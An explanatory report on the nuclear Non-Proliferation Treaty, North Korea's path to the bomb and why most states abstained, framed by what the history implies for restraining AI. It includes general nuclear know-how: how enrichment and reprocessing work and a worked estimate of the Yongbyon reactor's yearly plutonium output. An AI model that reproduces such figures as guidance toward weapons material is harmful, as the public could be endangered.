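# The partial failure of nuclear non-proliferation, North Korea's weapons programme, and what they imply for restraining AI

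## What non-proliferation is and how North Korea got the bomb

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Non-proliferation is the effort by governments to prevent it through treaties, inspections, trade controls, alliances and threats. The United States exploded the first bomb in 1945, and nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. American officials in the early 1960s expected many more, so the effort has had some success. North Korea is its clearest failure, as the only state to have joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of the bomb, left it and then built an arsenal.

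### What a bomb requires

A usable nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a design that makes the material explode, and a way to deliver it, usually a missile or an aircraft. Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. To get it, a state must either enrich natural uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically from the spent fuel (reprocessing).

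The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material rather than the knowledge. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, describes in the magazine Asterisk how quickly the knowledge spread despite official secrecy. A 1949 US intelligence report gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. Countries with modest resources, including Pakistan and South Africa, later built bombs too. Physicists in one country can rediscover what those in another have learned, but producing the material takes a plant with special equipment and years of operation.

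The US Congressional Research Service (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*, says that fissile material production also largely determines how many warheads a country can build, and of what type. A country may build fewer than its material allows. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that North Korea may have produced enough material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled perhaps 60.

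To deliver a nuclear warhead by missile, a state must also make it small enough for the missile and, for a long flight, able to survive the heat of re-entry. US intelligence judges that North Korea has intercontinental missiles that can reach the whole of the United States, but Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence of a working nuclear warhead for one. However, a US defence official testified in April 2026 that North Korean missiles can strike South Korea and Japan with nuclear warheads.

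Non-proliferation is harder to police because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, counts every state that runs a reactor or an enrichment plant as having some capability to make weapon material. Banning that capability would have meant banning nuclear power, which many governments in the 1960s wanted to have. The treaty they wrote is a compromise between restricting the capability and allowing nuclear power.

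### The bargain in the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in most other matters, but both wanted fewer nuclear powers. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed on 1 July 1968. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in May 1995. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, six of which set out the bargain.

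Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia took), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons.

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Under Article II, the others promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a country cannot avoid its obligations by calling its bomb something else. India, which had not joined the treaty, described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion.

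Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspection body in Vienna, and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the agency's accounting, measurement and inspection of that material. A state that joins late must start negotiating its agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. The article does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors to their own plants.

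In return, the unarmed states got two promises. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Without this article, the treaty probably could not have attracted so many members. But the article is also the treaty's largest weakness. A government can build an enrichment plant, declare it, admit the inspectors and remain a member in good standing while being, as Robichaud puts it in Asterisk, "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon".

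The other promise is Article VI, under which all members undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, with no deadline. The armed states can point to real cuts, since the United States and the Soviet Union had some 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended, and the United States and Russia now have about 10,500, including retired ones. Critics can reply that usable warheads worldwide rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, and that the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces expired that February without a replacement. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the NPT closed without a final document for the third time running. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Karim Haggag, calling this "another blow to the grand bargain". The complaint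 that the armed states have not kept their promise is serious for the treaty's legitimacy, but it probably explains little about North Korea, whose leaders justify their weapons by the threat they see from the United States and its allies.

Article X of the treaty allows a member to withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. The treaty sets no penalty for leaving and does not oblige a departing member to return what it acquired under Article IV, so other governments can do little during the notice period except bargain or threaten. The current case is Iran, where a member of parliament announced on 4 October 2026 that withdrawal was on the parliamentary agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran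 getting closer to its first nuke?*, while the foreign ministry maintained that Iran would keep to its obligations as long as it remained a member.

### The nine armed states

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their weapons do not breach it. South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either, but it has no nuclear programme. Other countries joined late. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also stayed out for decades. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling the six warheads it had secretly built.

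A newly armed state can join the treaty only if it disarms first. India could not join as a nuclear-weapon state today because its first test came seven years after the cut-off date. Changing that date would take an amendment, which Article VIII says must be approved by a majority of all members, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member on the IAEA's governing board.

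The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Usable" warheads are those in military stockpiles, and the last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test | Standing under the NPT | Usable warheads | All warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Recognised as armed | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | Recognised as armed | 4,400 | 5,420 |
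| United Kingdom | 1952 | Recognised as armed | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | Recognised as armed | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | Recognised as armed | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | No confirmed test; first bomb probably 1967 | Never joined | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 | 60 | 60 |
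| **Total** | | | **9,745** | **12,187** |

The four nuclear-armed states outside the recognised five together have 510 usable warheads, about 5 per cent of the total. Israel's figure is among the least certain because its government has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

### Who checks, and who enforces

The IAEA can audit a state's records, measure its nuclear material and inspect its plants, but only as far as the state has agreed. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the government declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration. This works well for detecting cheating at declared sites but poorly for finding secret ones. In the 1990s the agency learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that North Korea and Romania had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information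 and wider access. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states had brought it into force when Robichaud wrote in Asterisk in 2023.

The IAEA cannot do even the basic work in North Korea. Its inspectors have had no access since 2009, so it follows the programme through satellite images and open sources, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, used those images to report in November 2026 that another extension of the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, was complete on the outside. It is much harder to tell from satellite images what the centrifuges inside will produce.

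The agency also cannot punish states. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such action, and they are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed. The Council has had sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them, as Anews noted in *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026).

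### North Korea's path

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1985 | North Korea joins the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state |
| 1992 | Its safeguards agreement takes effect and IAEA inspections under it begin |
| 1994 | It signs the Agreed Framework with the United States, freezing its plutonium production in return for energy aid |
| 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the NPT |
| 2006 to 2017 | It conducts six nuclear tests, the last on 3 September 2017 |
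| 2019 | A summit in Hanoi between Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump ends without a deal |
| 2026 | It has about 60 assembled warheads, on Kristensen and Korda's January estimate, and is enlarging its enrichment capacity |

Article III of the treaty gave North Korea eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. That period ended in 1987 at the latest, but the agreement did not take effect until 1992. Inspectors then found evidence of more plutonium work than the government had declared. The Agreed Framework put that dispute on hold for some years and then collapsed, and North Korea invoked Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause. It tested a nuclear explosive in 2006, twenty-one years after promising never to make one.

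The tests grew in yield, and North Korea described the device it tested in September 2017 as a hydrogen bomb. In 2018 it announced that it had achieved its goals, would stop testing, and had blown up the entrances to two test tunnels. The IAEA saw signs of restoration work there in March 2022, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that the site was ready for a seventh test whenever the government wanted one.

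Nobody outside the country has counted the warheads, so estimates depend on inferring how much material the plants have made and how much of it goes into each bomb. The Congressional Research Service's October 2026 figure of about 50 matches SIPRI's estimate for January 2025, so it may be a year behind. South Korea's defence minister cited a range of 80 to 120 in August 2026, but he attributed it to private research organisations and said he could not officially confirm it, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea's Kim urges wider tactical nuclear weapons deployment on facility tour* (2026). Sixty is a reasonable working number. Kristensen and Korda think that nearly all of the warheads are simpler fission weapons and only a few are thermonuclear.

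The arsenal is unlikely to shrink soon. In late November 2026, days after ignoring Trump's offer to meet, Kim toured nuclear plants and called for more weapons, as PBS News reported in *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). He called the country's nuclear status "absolutely inviolable" and warned that he would treat any attempt to deny it as a declaration of war.

People who want to restrain AI study this history because the bomb is a rare case of a powerful technology that many states could have acquired but chose not to. They also study it because the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI would probably need "something like an IAEA". North Korea matters to them as much as the successes do, since an agreement between AI rivals would also have to cope with a member that joins, cheats and then leaves.

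## How many states stopped short of the bomb, and why

### Forecasts and outcomes

People usually measure the success of non-proliferation against a warning President John F. Kennedy gave on 21 March 1963. Asked whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty after years of failed talks, Kennedy (1963) replied in *The President's News Conference* that "unless we are successful" the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 nations had the bomb.

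There were six nuclear powers in 1970 and seven in 1975. There are nine now, still fewer than Kennedy feared there would be by 1970.

People who quote Kennedy's forecast tend to leave out that he was describing what might happen without a test ban, which he was arguing for. According to Asterisk, his numbers came from a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara named eight countries that might have nuclear weapons by 1973. He expected many more to follow soon after, because the cost of a bomb might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was at the time.

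| Country on McNamara's list | What happened |
|---|---|
| China | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Probably built its first bomb in 1967 |
| India | Tested in 1974, a year after McNamara's date |
| South Africa | Built six warheads, then dismantled them |
| Sweden | Considered the bomb seriously, then gave it up |
| Australia | Considered the bomb seriously, then gave it up |
| Japan | Never built one |
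| West Germany | Never built one |

Half the countries on McNamara's list built a bomb, though only China and Israel did so by his date. The other four never built one, although they were rich and industrialised and could have. Pakistan and North Korea, which were far poorer and not on the list, did. Forecasters at the time paid too much attention to what countries could do and too little to what their governments wanted. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, was generalising from a handful of cases when he wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to.

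Counting actual programmes is a better measure of policy than the gap between forecast and outcome, since part of that gap may just be bad forecasting. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) covers the whole nuclear age and lists 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver: today's nine nuclear powers and South Africa. (The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives sixteen launches in its summary of the paper.)

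Fourteen countries looked into the bomb and never started work on it, and another seven started but did not finish. Ten of the seventeen countries that launched a programme succeeded, and seven of them had built or exploded a device by 1974. Of the ten that had not, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea later succeeded. Export controls and foreign pressure, which grew after 1974, may explain part of this, but the early group also included the world's strongest states, which nobody was in a position to stop.

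These totals depend on what counts as a programme. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke, in their own dataset, list no programme for Australia, because its scientists worked on a British project in the 1950s, and none for Egypt, because it never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium.

Some countries pursued the bomb after promising not to. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, names Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq as NPT members that did so in secret. South Korea and Taiwan, whose 1970s programmes overlapped with their membership, bring the number to seven. Romania, which did secret plutonium work, is a borderline case. Of these countries, only North Korea built a bomb, and it left the treaty before testing one.

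### How much the treaty did

Seven cheats among some 190 members is a good record, but it does not show that the treaty caused the restraint. Governments choose whether to join, and one with no interest in the bomb gives up nothing by promising not to build it. The political scientist Richard Betts concluded that the treaty is an effect of non-proliferation, not a cause.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* uses three imaginary countries to explain the problem. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and joins the treaty for the nuclear trade and the good reputation. The second wants them but joins under pressure from its allies, then finds that inspections and the threat of sanctions make a programme too risky. The third joins under a government that intends to keep its promise. A later government regrets the decision, but expelling the inspectors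 would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains the second and third countries but makes no difference to the first. Outsiders cannot tell the three apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions.

Researchers cannot test by experiment whether the treaty reduced proliferation, because they cannot rerun history without it or assign countries to it at random. They have had to compare countries that joined with countries that did not, and their results conflict. Of thirteen statistical studies that CSIS lists, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

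In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get closer to an experiment. For each country-year (one country in one year), they estimated from the country's circumstances how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched country-years that were very similar on this and other measures, except that one country had joined and the other had not. If the two are alike in everything else that matters, any difference in their behaviour should come from the treaty.

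In the matched sample, which compared similar country-years inside and outside the treaty, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member. They also found that members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but it is not proof. Researchers can match countries only on factors they can measure. If some governments privately wanted the bomb more than their circumstances suggested, and stayed out of the treaty for that reason, researchers using this method would credit the treaty with a difference that came from those governments' intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

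The small number of cases is another weakness. There have been seventeen programmes in the whole nuclear age, and it is unclear when several of them began and ended, so a researcher who reclassifies a few can change the result. Treaty membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975 and is now almost universal, which leaves few non-members for comparison, so the evidence has to come largely from the early decades.

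Still, the treaty could plausibly have this effect in several ways. Inspections make secret work riskier. Membership also gives some people at home, such as the operators of nuclear power stations, a reason to oppose a weapons programme, because they would suffer if foreign suppliers cut them off. And it reassures neighbours, who might otherwise build a bomb because they expect the country next door to build one. Latin American governments went further than the NPT with the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, under which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons.

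Robichaud suggests in Asterisk that the resulting norm against acquiring the bomb may matter more than alliances, controls or threats. This is even harder to test than the treaty's effect, because the governments that respect a norm are usually those that had the least need to break it.

The treaty probably reduced proliferation. But Fuhrmann and Lupu's nearly sixfold difference is more likely too large than too small, because some of the governments most determined to get the bomb never joined.

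### Protection, and the threat to withdraw it

A government that gives up the bomb still needs some way to defend itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) describes how each superpower protected many countries without nuclear weapons. Those countries could do without a bomb if they were certain their protector would defend them against the other superpower. Of the four countries on McNamara's list that never built a bomb, only neutral Sweden had no American security guarantee.

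A protector can also threaten to withdraw its guarantee. After India's test in 1974, the United States repeated its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that would forgo nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Robichaud describes these arrangements as transactional, because allies received protection on the condition that they gave up the bomb.

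The American threat to withdraw military protection may have done more than the promise of protection to keep West Germany from building the bomb. The country lay on the front line of the Cold War and could not have held off Soviet forces alone, and several of its leaders in the 1950s and 1960s wanted at least the option of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argued in 2015 that American protection did not remove this wish, and that the West Germans gave way because Washington made that protection depend on their restraint. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

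This kind of pressure works only if the ally depends heavily on its protector's forces and believes they might actually leave. The threat is empty if the protector would obviously never withdraw them. But if the protector looks likely to withdraw them even if the ally complies, the ally has good reason to start on a bomb while it still has time.

South Korea in the 1970s shows both effects. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. President Park Chung-hee concluded that he could not count on the Americans and began a secret weapons programme, which included a plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials found out and threatened his government's access to finance for nuclear power and, more seriously, the rest of the alliance. The fear of losing American protection did much to stop the programme. South Korea ratified the NPT in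 1975 and cancelled the French plant early the next year.

Taiwan was harder to stop. Its government began weapons work after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and continued after ratifying the NPT in 1970. In the 1970s it promised Washington that it would give up reprocessing, but it secretly resumed weapons work. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and the Americans then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor the programme depended on. Pressure from an ally can work, but it may take years of monitoring, and in Taiwan it also required an informant.

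It is also unclear which part of American protection made the difference. The historian Hal Brands, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), wonders how much credit should go to the guarantee itself and how much to the troops who made it believable. The two are difficult to separate in West Germany and South Korea, since both had large American garrisons. The distinction matters for any government that hopes to reassure an ally with a written promise alone.

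The United States also did not always want its allies to join the NPT. Henry Kissinger secretly advised Japan against ratifying it because he wanted China to remain unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. He changed his advice only after India's nuclear test, when the United States and Canada began threatening to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified.

### South Africa's change of mind

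South Africa had no protector to lose. Its white-minority government built its bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, when apartheid had isolated it from most of the world and its army was fighting in Angola against forces backed by Cuban troops and Soviet weapons.

By the end of the 1980s both the threat and the government's aims had changed. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. The Cold War was ending, and F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, wanted to bring South Africa out of isolation and was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule. He had the warheads dismantled before the country joined the NPT, and told the public about them only in 1993.

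South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up weapons, but they had inherited them when the Soviet Union broke up.

South Africa's disarmament is encouraging but hard to learn from, because several possible reasons for it arose together. De Klerk's government lost its main military reason for the bomb in the same years in which it wanted foreign acceptance. It may also have preferred not to leave nuclear weapons to the black-majority government it expected to follow. Any one of these reasons might have been enough, or all of them might have been necessary.

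Foreign pressure played a smaller part. In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Brands credits the United States with helping to keep South Africa from revealing its bombs before it got rid of them. As with Israel and Pakistan, American officials first tried to prevent a bomb and, when that failed, urged the government to hide it and not to test. The secrecy probably made disarmament easier for de Klerk, because his voters had not learned to be proud of the bombs.

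### Collusion between the superpowers

Restraining its allies would have been a poor policy for the United States if the Soviet Union had let its own allies arm. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman centre *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) on this problem and try to combine two older views of the NPT.

Some see the treaty as a grand bargain, in which most countries willingly gave up the bomb in return for other benefits. Others see it as a cartel, in which countries with the bomb forced everyone else to go without. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model, which calculates what each government should do given what it expects from the others, and conclude that the bargain and the cartel depend on each other.

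According to this argument, some governments will want the bomb whatever anyone offers them, so the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers can use it on only a few countries, and most of the others must comply voluntarily. But a country that abstains while its rival arms is worse off than before, so it will comply only if it expects the superpowers to restrain its rival too. If the superpowers stopped using coercion, the willing countries would lose that confidence, and if those countries stopped complying, there would be too many to coerce.

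The superpowers also had to work together. If Washington had pressed its allies to forgo the bomb while Moscow did nothing, only the United States would have strained its alliances, and the Soviet Union could have taken advantage by letting its own allies arm. By colluding, the two governments shared the strain, and neither could exploit the other's restraint.

Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to their early experience with nuclear-armed allies. France took an independent line in NATO, and China broke with Moscow. They support their theory with documents on how the two superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT, and with data on how each reacted when a country failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially.

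The theory explains why the regime's effect is hard to measure statistically. Many governments joined because they did not want a bomb, but that may have been partly because they expected the superpowers to stop their rivals from getting one. If so, comparing members with non-members will miss some of the effect, since the regime made non-members safer too.

Historians have doubts about the details. Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, thinks Soviet fear of a West German bomb mattered more than the quarrels with France and China. He also gives more weight to the Soviet Union catching up with the American arsenal, after which each side could destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe. Above all, he argues that the two governments put other strategic aims first whenever these clashed with non-proliferation.

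Pakistan's case supports him on this point. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on American objections to the Pakistani programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being". The collusion stopped many countries, but it failed to stop one whose help a superpower badly wanted.

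It is less clear what has held the regime together since the Soviet Union collapsed. CSIS points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined the NPT after the Cold War, and that its members made it permanent in 1995, when only one superpower was left. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that American dominance replaced superpower collusion in sustaining the regime. In their view, the end of the Cold War strengthened non-proliferation because a country that resisted one superpower could no longer escape the pressure by playing it off against the other.

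The two accounts differ on the 1990s but have similar implications for today. The United States is no longer so dominant, and it cooperates little with Russia or China. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that the three countries should cooperate again because their rivalry is weakening the regime that earlier cooperation supported.

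### Why none of this held North Korea

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, classify countries by the threat they faced, their power compared with their adversaries, and the protection they had from allies. In the early 1990s North Korea was badly placed on all three. It had fought the United States and South Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the war had ended in an armistice without a peace treaty. Its economy had fallen far behind the South's. The Soviet Union opened diplomatic relations with South Korea in 1990 and broke up the next year, and China opened relations with the South in 1992. North Korea still had a defence treaty with China, but its founder, Kim Il-sung, could no longer be sure what his allies would do in a war.

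When the Soviet Union stopped protecting North Korea, it also lost influence over it. The United States could threaten to leave South Korea because it had troops there. By 1992 nobody could make a similar threat to North Korea. China had leverage because it supplied much of the North's fuel and food. But if it had cut these off and the North had collapsed, China might have had refugees and an American ally on its border.

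Collusion brought North Korea into the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union pressed it to join and promised it nuclear power reactors in return. This was the sort of discipline that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it depended on the Soviet government, which collapsed six years later.

The other reasons to abstain were also weak. North Korea had no nuclear power industry that foreign suppliers could cut off, and its people could not vote out a government whose choices harmed them. The threat of sanctions deters governments that depend on foreign trade, and North Korea had comparatively little trade to lose. International disapproval had not changed its behaviour much in other matters. North Korea also did not change course as South Africa did, since Kim Il-sung, his son and his grandson have ruled in turn and faced the same adversaries throughout.

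North Korea left the treaty. CSIS reads the order of events in the treaty's favour, arguing that the government evidently preferred to build its bomb without inspectors present. That is a fair point, and it suggests that membership was an obstacle. But members could leave with three months' notice, and North Korea was willing to accept the consequences.

Pakistan, like North Korea, was willing to endure great hardship to get the bomb, and it eventually built one. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that his people would eat grass or leaves to get it. Both governments faced a stronger enemy and doubted that anyone else would protect them. Most non-proliferation tools work by changing what a government expects to gain or lose from building a bomb, and they had little chance of success where leaders thought the survival of the state was at stake.

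### Three failed reviews

NPT members review the treaty at a conference about every five years, and they adopt a final document only if no member objects. Three conferences in a row have failed to adopt one, starting in 2015, when the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked the draft because it referred to Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

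The 2026 NPT review conference, which diplomats from 130 states attended in New York, ended on 22 May after four weeks. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle was one line in an eight-page draft: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he saw that there was no consensus.

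Delegates disagreed about who was to blame. In the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American representative accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage". The Iranian representative replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them and were now misusing the conference. Both positions have some merit. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. But a country that admits inspectors expects some safety in return, and the attacks cast doubt on whether it will get it.

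Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure, but suggests that another dispute might have blocked the text anyway. The United States proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran opposed this and the proposal failed.

The draft had also become much weaker by then. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, complains that the five recognised nuclear powers forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. Although the five argued publicly about their arsenals, they cooperated to remove references to a ban on striking first with nuclear weapons, a successor to New START and a halt in producing fissile material.

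The nuclear powers did not cooperate on North Korea. In the final round the president dropped a paragraph on its nuclear programme, which angered South Korea and Japan. Russia had apparently objected to the paragraph, even though the Soviet Union had helped to write the treaty and had pushed North Korea to join it. North Korea is the only member to have left the treaty and built the bomb. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the nuclear powers were damaging both halves of the regime, because they offered other countries less in the bargain and no longer acted together against those that broke it.

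Hostility between the great powers need not have this effect. Chatham House recalls the 1985 conference, held when nuclear arsenals were near their peak and four years after Israel had destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union put their differences aside and helped the members reach agreement.

The lack of a final document does not necessarily mean the treaty is in danger, though, since it survived the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, which also ended without one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, reminded UN reporters that members' legal obligations remain in force, though she asked governments to take three failures in a row very seriously. The next conference is in 2031. A better sign of trouble would be if a member able to build a bomb started to think it needed one.

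### South Korea considers a bomb again

South Korea is the most obvious candidate. It has a large nuclear power industry, advanced missiles and a hostile neighbour with about 60 warheads. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that he deeply regretted the conference's failure to send even a simple message about North Korea.

The main argument for a South Korean bomb is that the United States might not keep its promise to defend the South. When it first made that promise, North Korea could not strike American cities. Now that North Korean missiles probably can, South Koreans ask whether a president would risk San Francisco to save Seoul. Supporters of a bomb add that the next president may value alliances less.

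Opponents reply that a South Korean bomb could bring about the dangers it is meant to guard against. South Korea would have to leave the NPT, risking sanctions on its export-dependent economy and the loss of imported fuel for its reactors. It might also lose the American troops whose possible departure was the reason for wanting a bomb. North Korea would have a motive to attack before the new weapons were ready.

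President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility of a South Korean bomb in January 2023. That April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. The declaration repeated the bargain of the 1970s, with more reassurance and less open threat. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected a South Korean bomb.

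The South Korean public is much keener on nuclear weapons than its governments. Most polls between 2022 and 2025 found that 60 to 80 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have them. This overstates their determination, because respondents face no consequences for saying yes, and support tends to fall when the question mentions sanctions or the departure of American troops. But a future president who wanted a bomb would not have to start by persuading the voters, and could invoke the same withdrawal clause that North Korea used, naming North Korea's arsenal as the extraordinary event the clause requires.

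## Controlling nuclear material and technology

A government that decides to build a bomb, as a future South Korean government might, still has to make the fissile material, and other governments can refuse to sell it the equipment. Such refusals slowed several programmes, but North Korea now produces plutonium and highly enriched uranium and keeps adding capacity.

### Plutonium from a reactor

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. In a reactor, uranium-235 atoms split and release neutrons, some of which strike uranium-238 atoms and begin turning them into plutonium-239. The operators remove the spent fuel, leave it to cool in a pond, and then dissolve it in acid behind thick shielding. They use solvents to separate the plutonium from the uranium and the intensely radioactive waste.

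Heavier isotopes of plutonium build up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. These isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons, so weapon designers prefer plutonium that is over 90 per cent plutonium-239. Operators get it by removing the fuel early. The plutonium in a typical power station's spent fuel is only 50 to 60 per cent plutonium-239, but according to the fissile-material appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, even this is usable in a first-generation weapon.

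North Korea makes its plutonium in a reactor at Yongbyon with a nominal output of 5 megawatts of electricity. Its heat output is about 25 megawatts, and this is the figure that determines how much plutonium it makes. In a reactor of this type, each megawatt of heat sustained for a day leaves roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium in the fuel. If the reactor runs for three quarters of the year, or 274 days, the sum is:

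25 MW × 274 days × 0.9 g = about 6,200 g, or roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year

The IAEA assumes that a state could make one bomb from 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a significant quantity. The reactor makes about three quarters of that amount, or 6 kg, a year. But the IAEA's figure allows for losses in manufacture, and the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg, so one bomb a year is a fair rule of thumb.

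The stockpile is much smaller than four decades of steady operation would have produced. According to the same appendix, North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg of separated plutonium in 2008 and unloaded more fuel in 2009, 2016 and 2018. The appendix estimates that about 40 kg remained at the beginning of 2025, after subtracting what the six nuclear tests used. The stockpile is small mainly because the reactor stood idle for long periods. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) records that inspectors stayed at Yongbyon from 1994 to 2002 to monitor a freeze, and again from 2007 to 2009. North Korea also stopped building two much larger reactors in 1994, designed for 50 and 200 megawatts of electricity, and never resumed construction.

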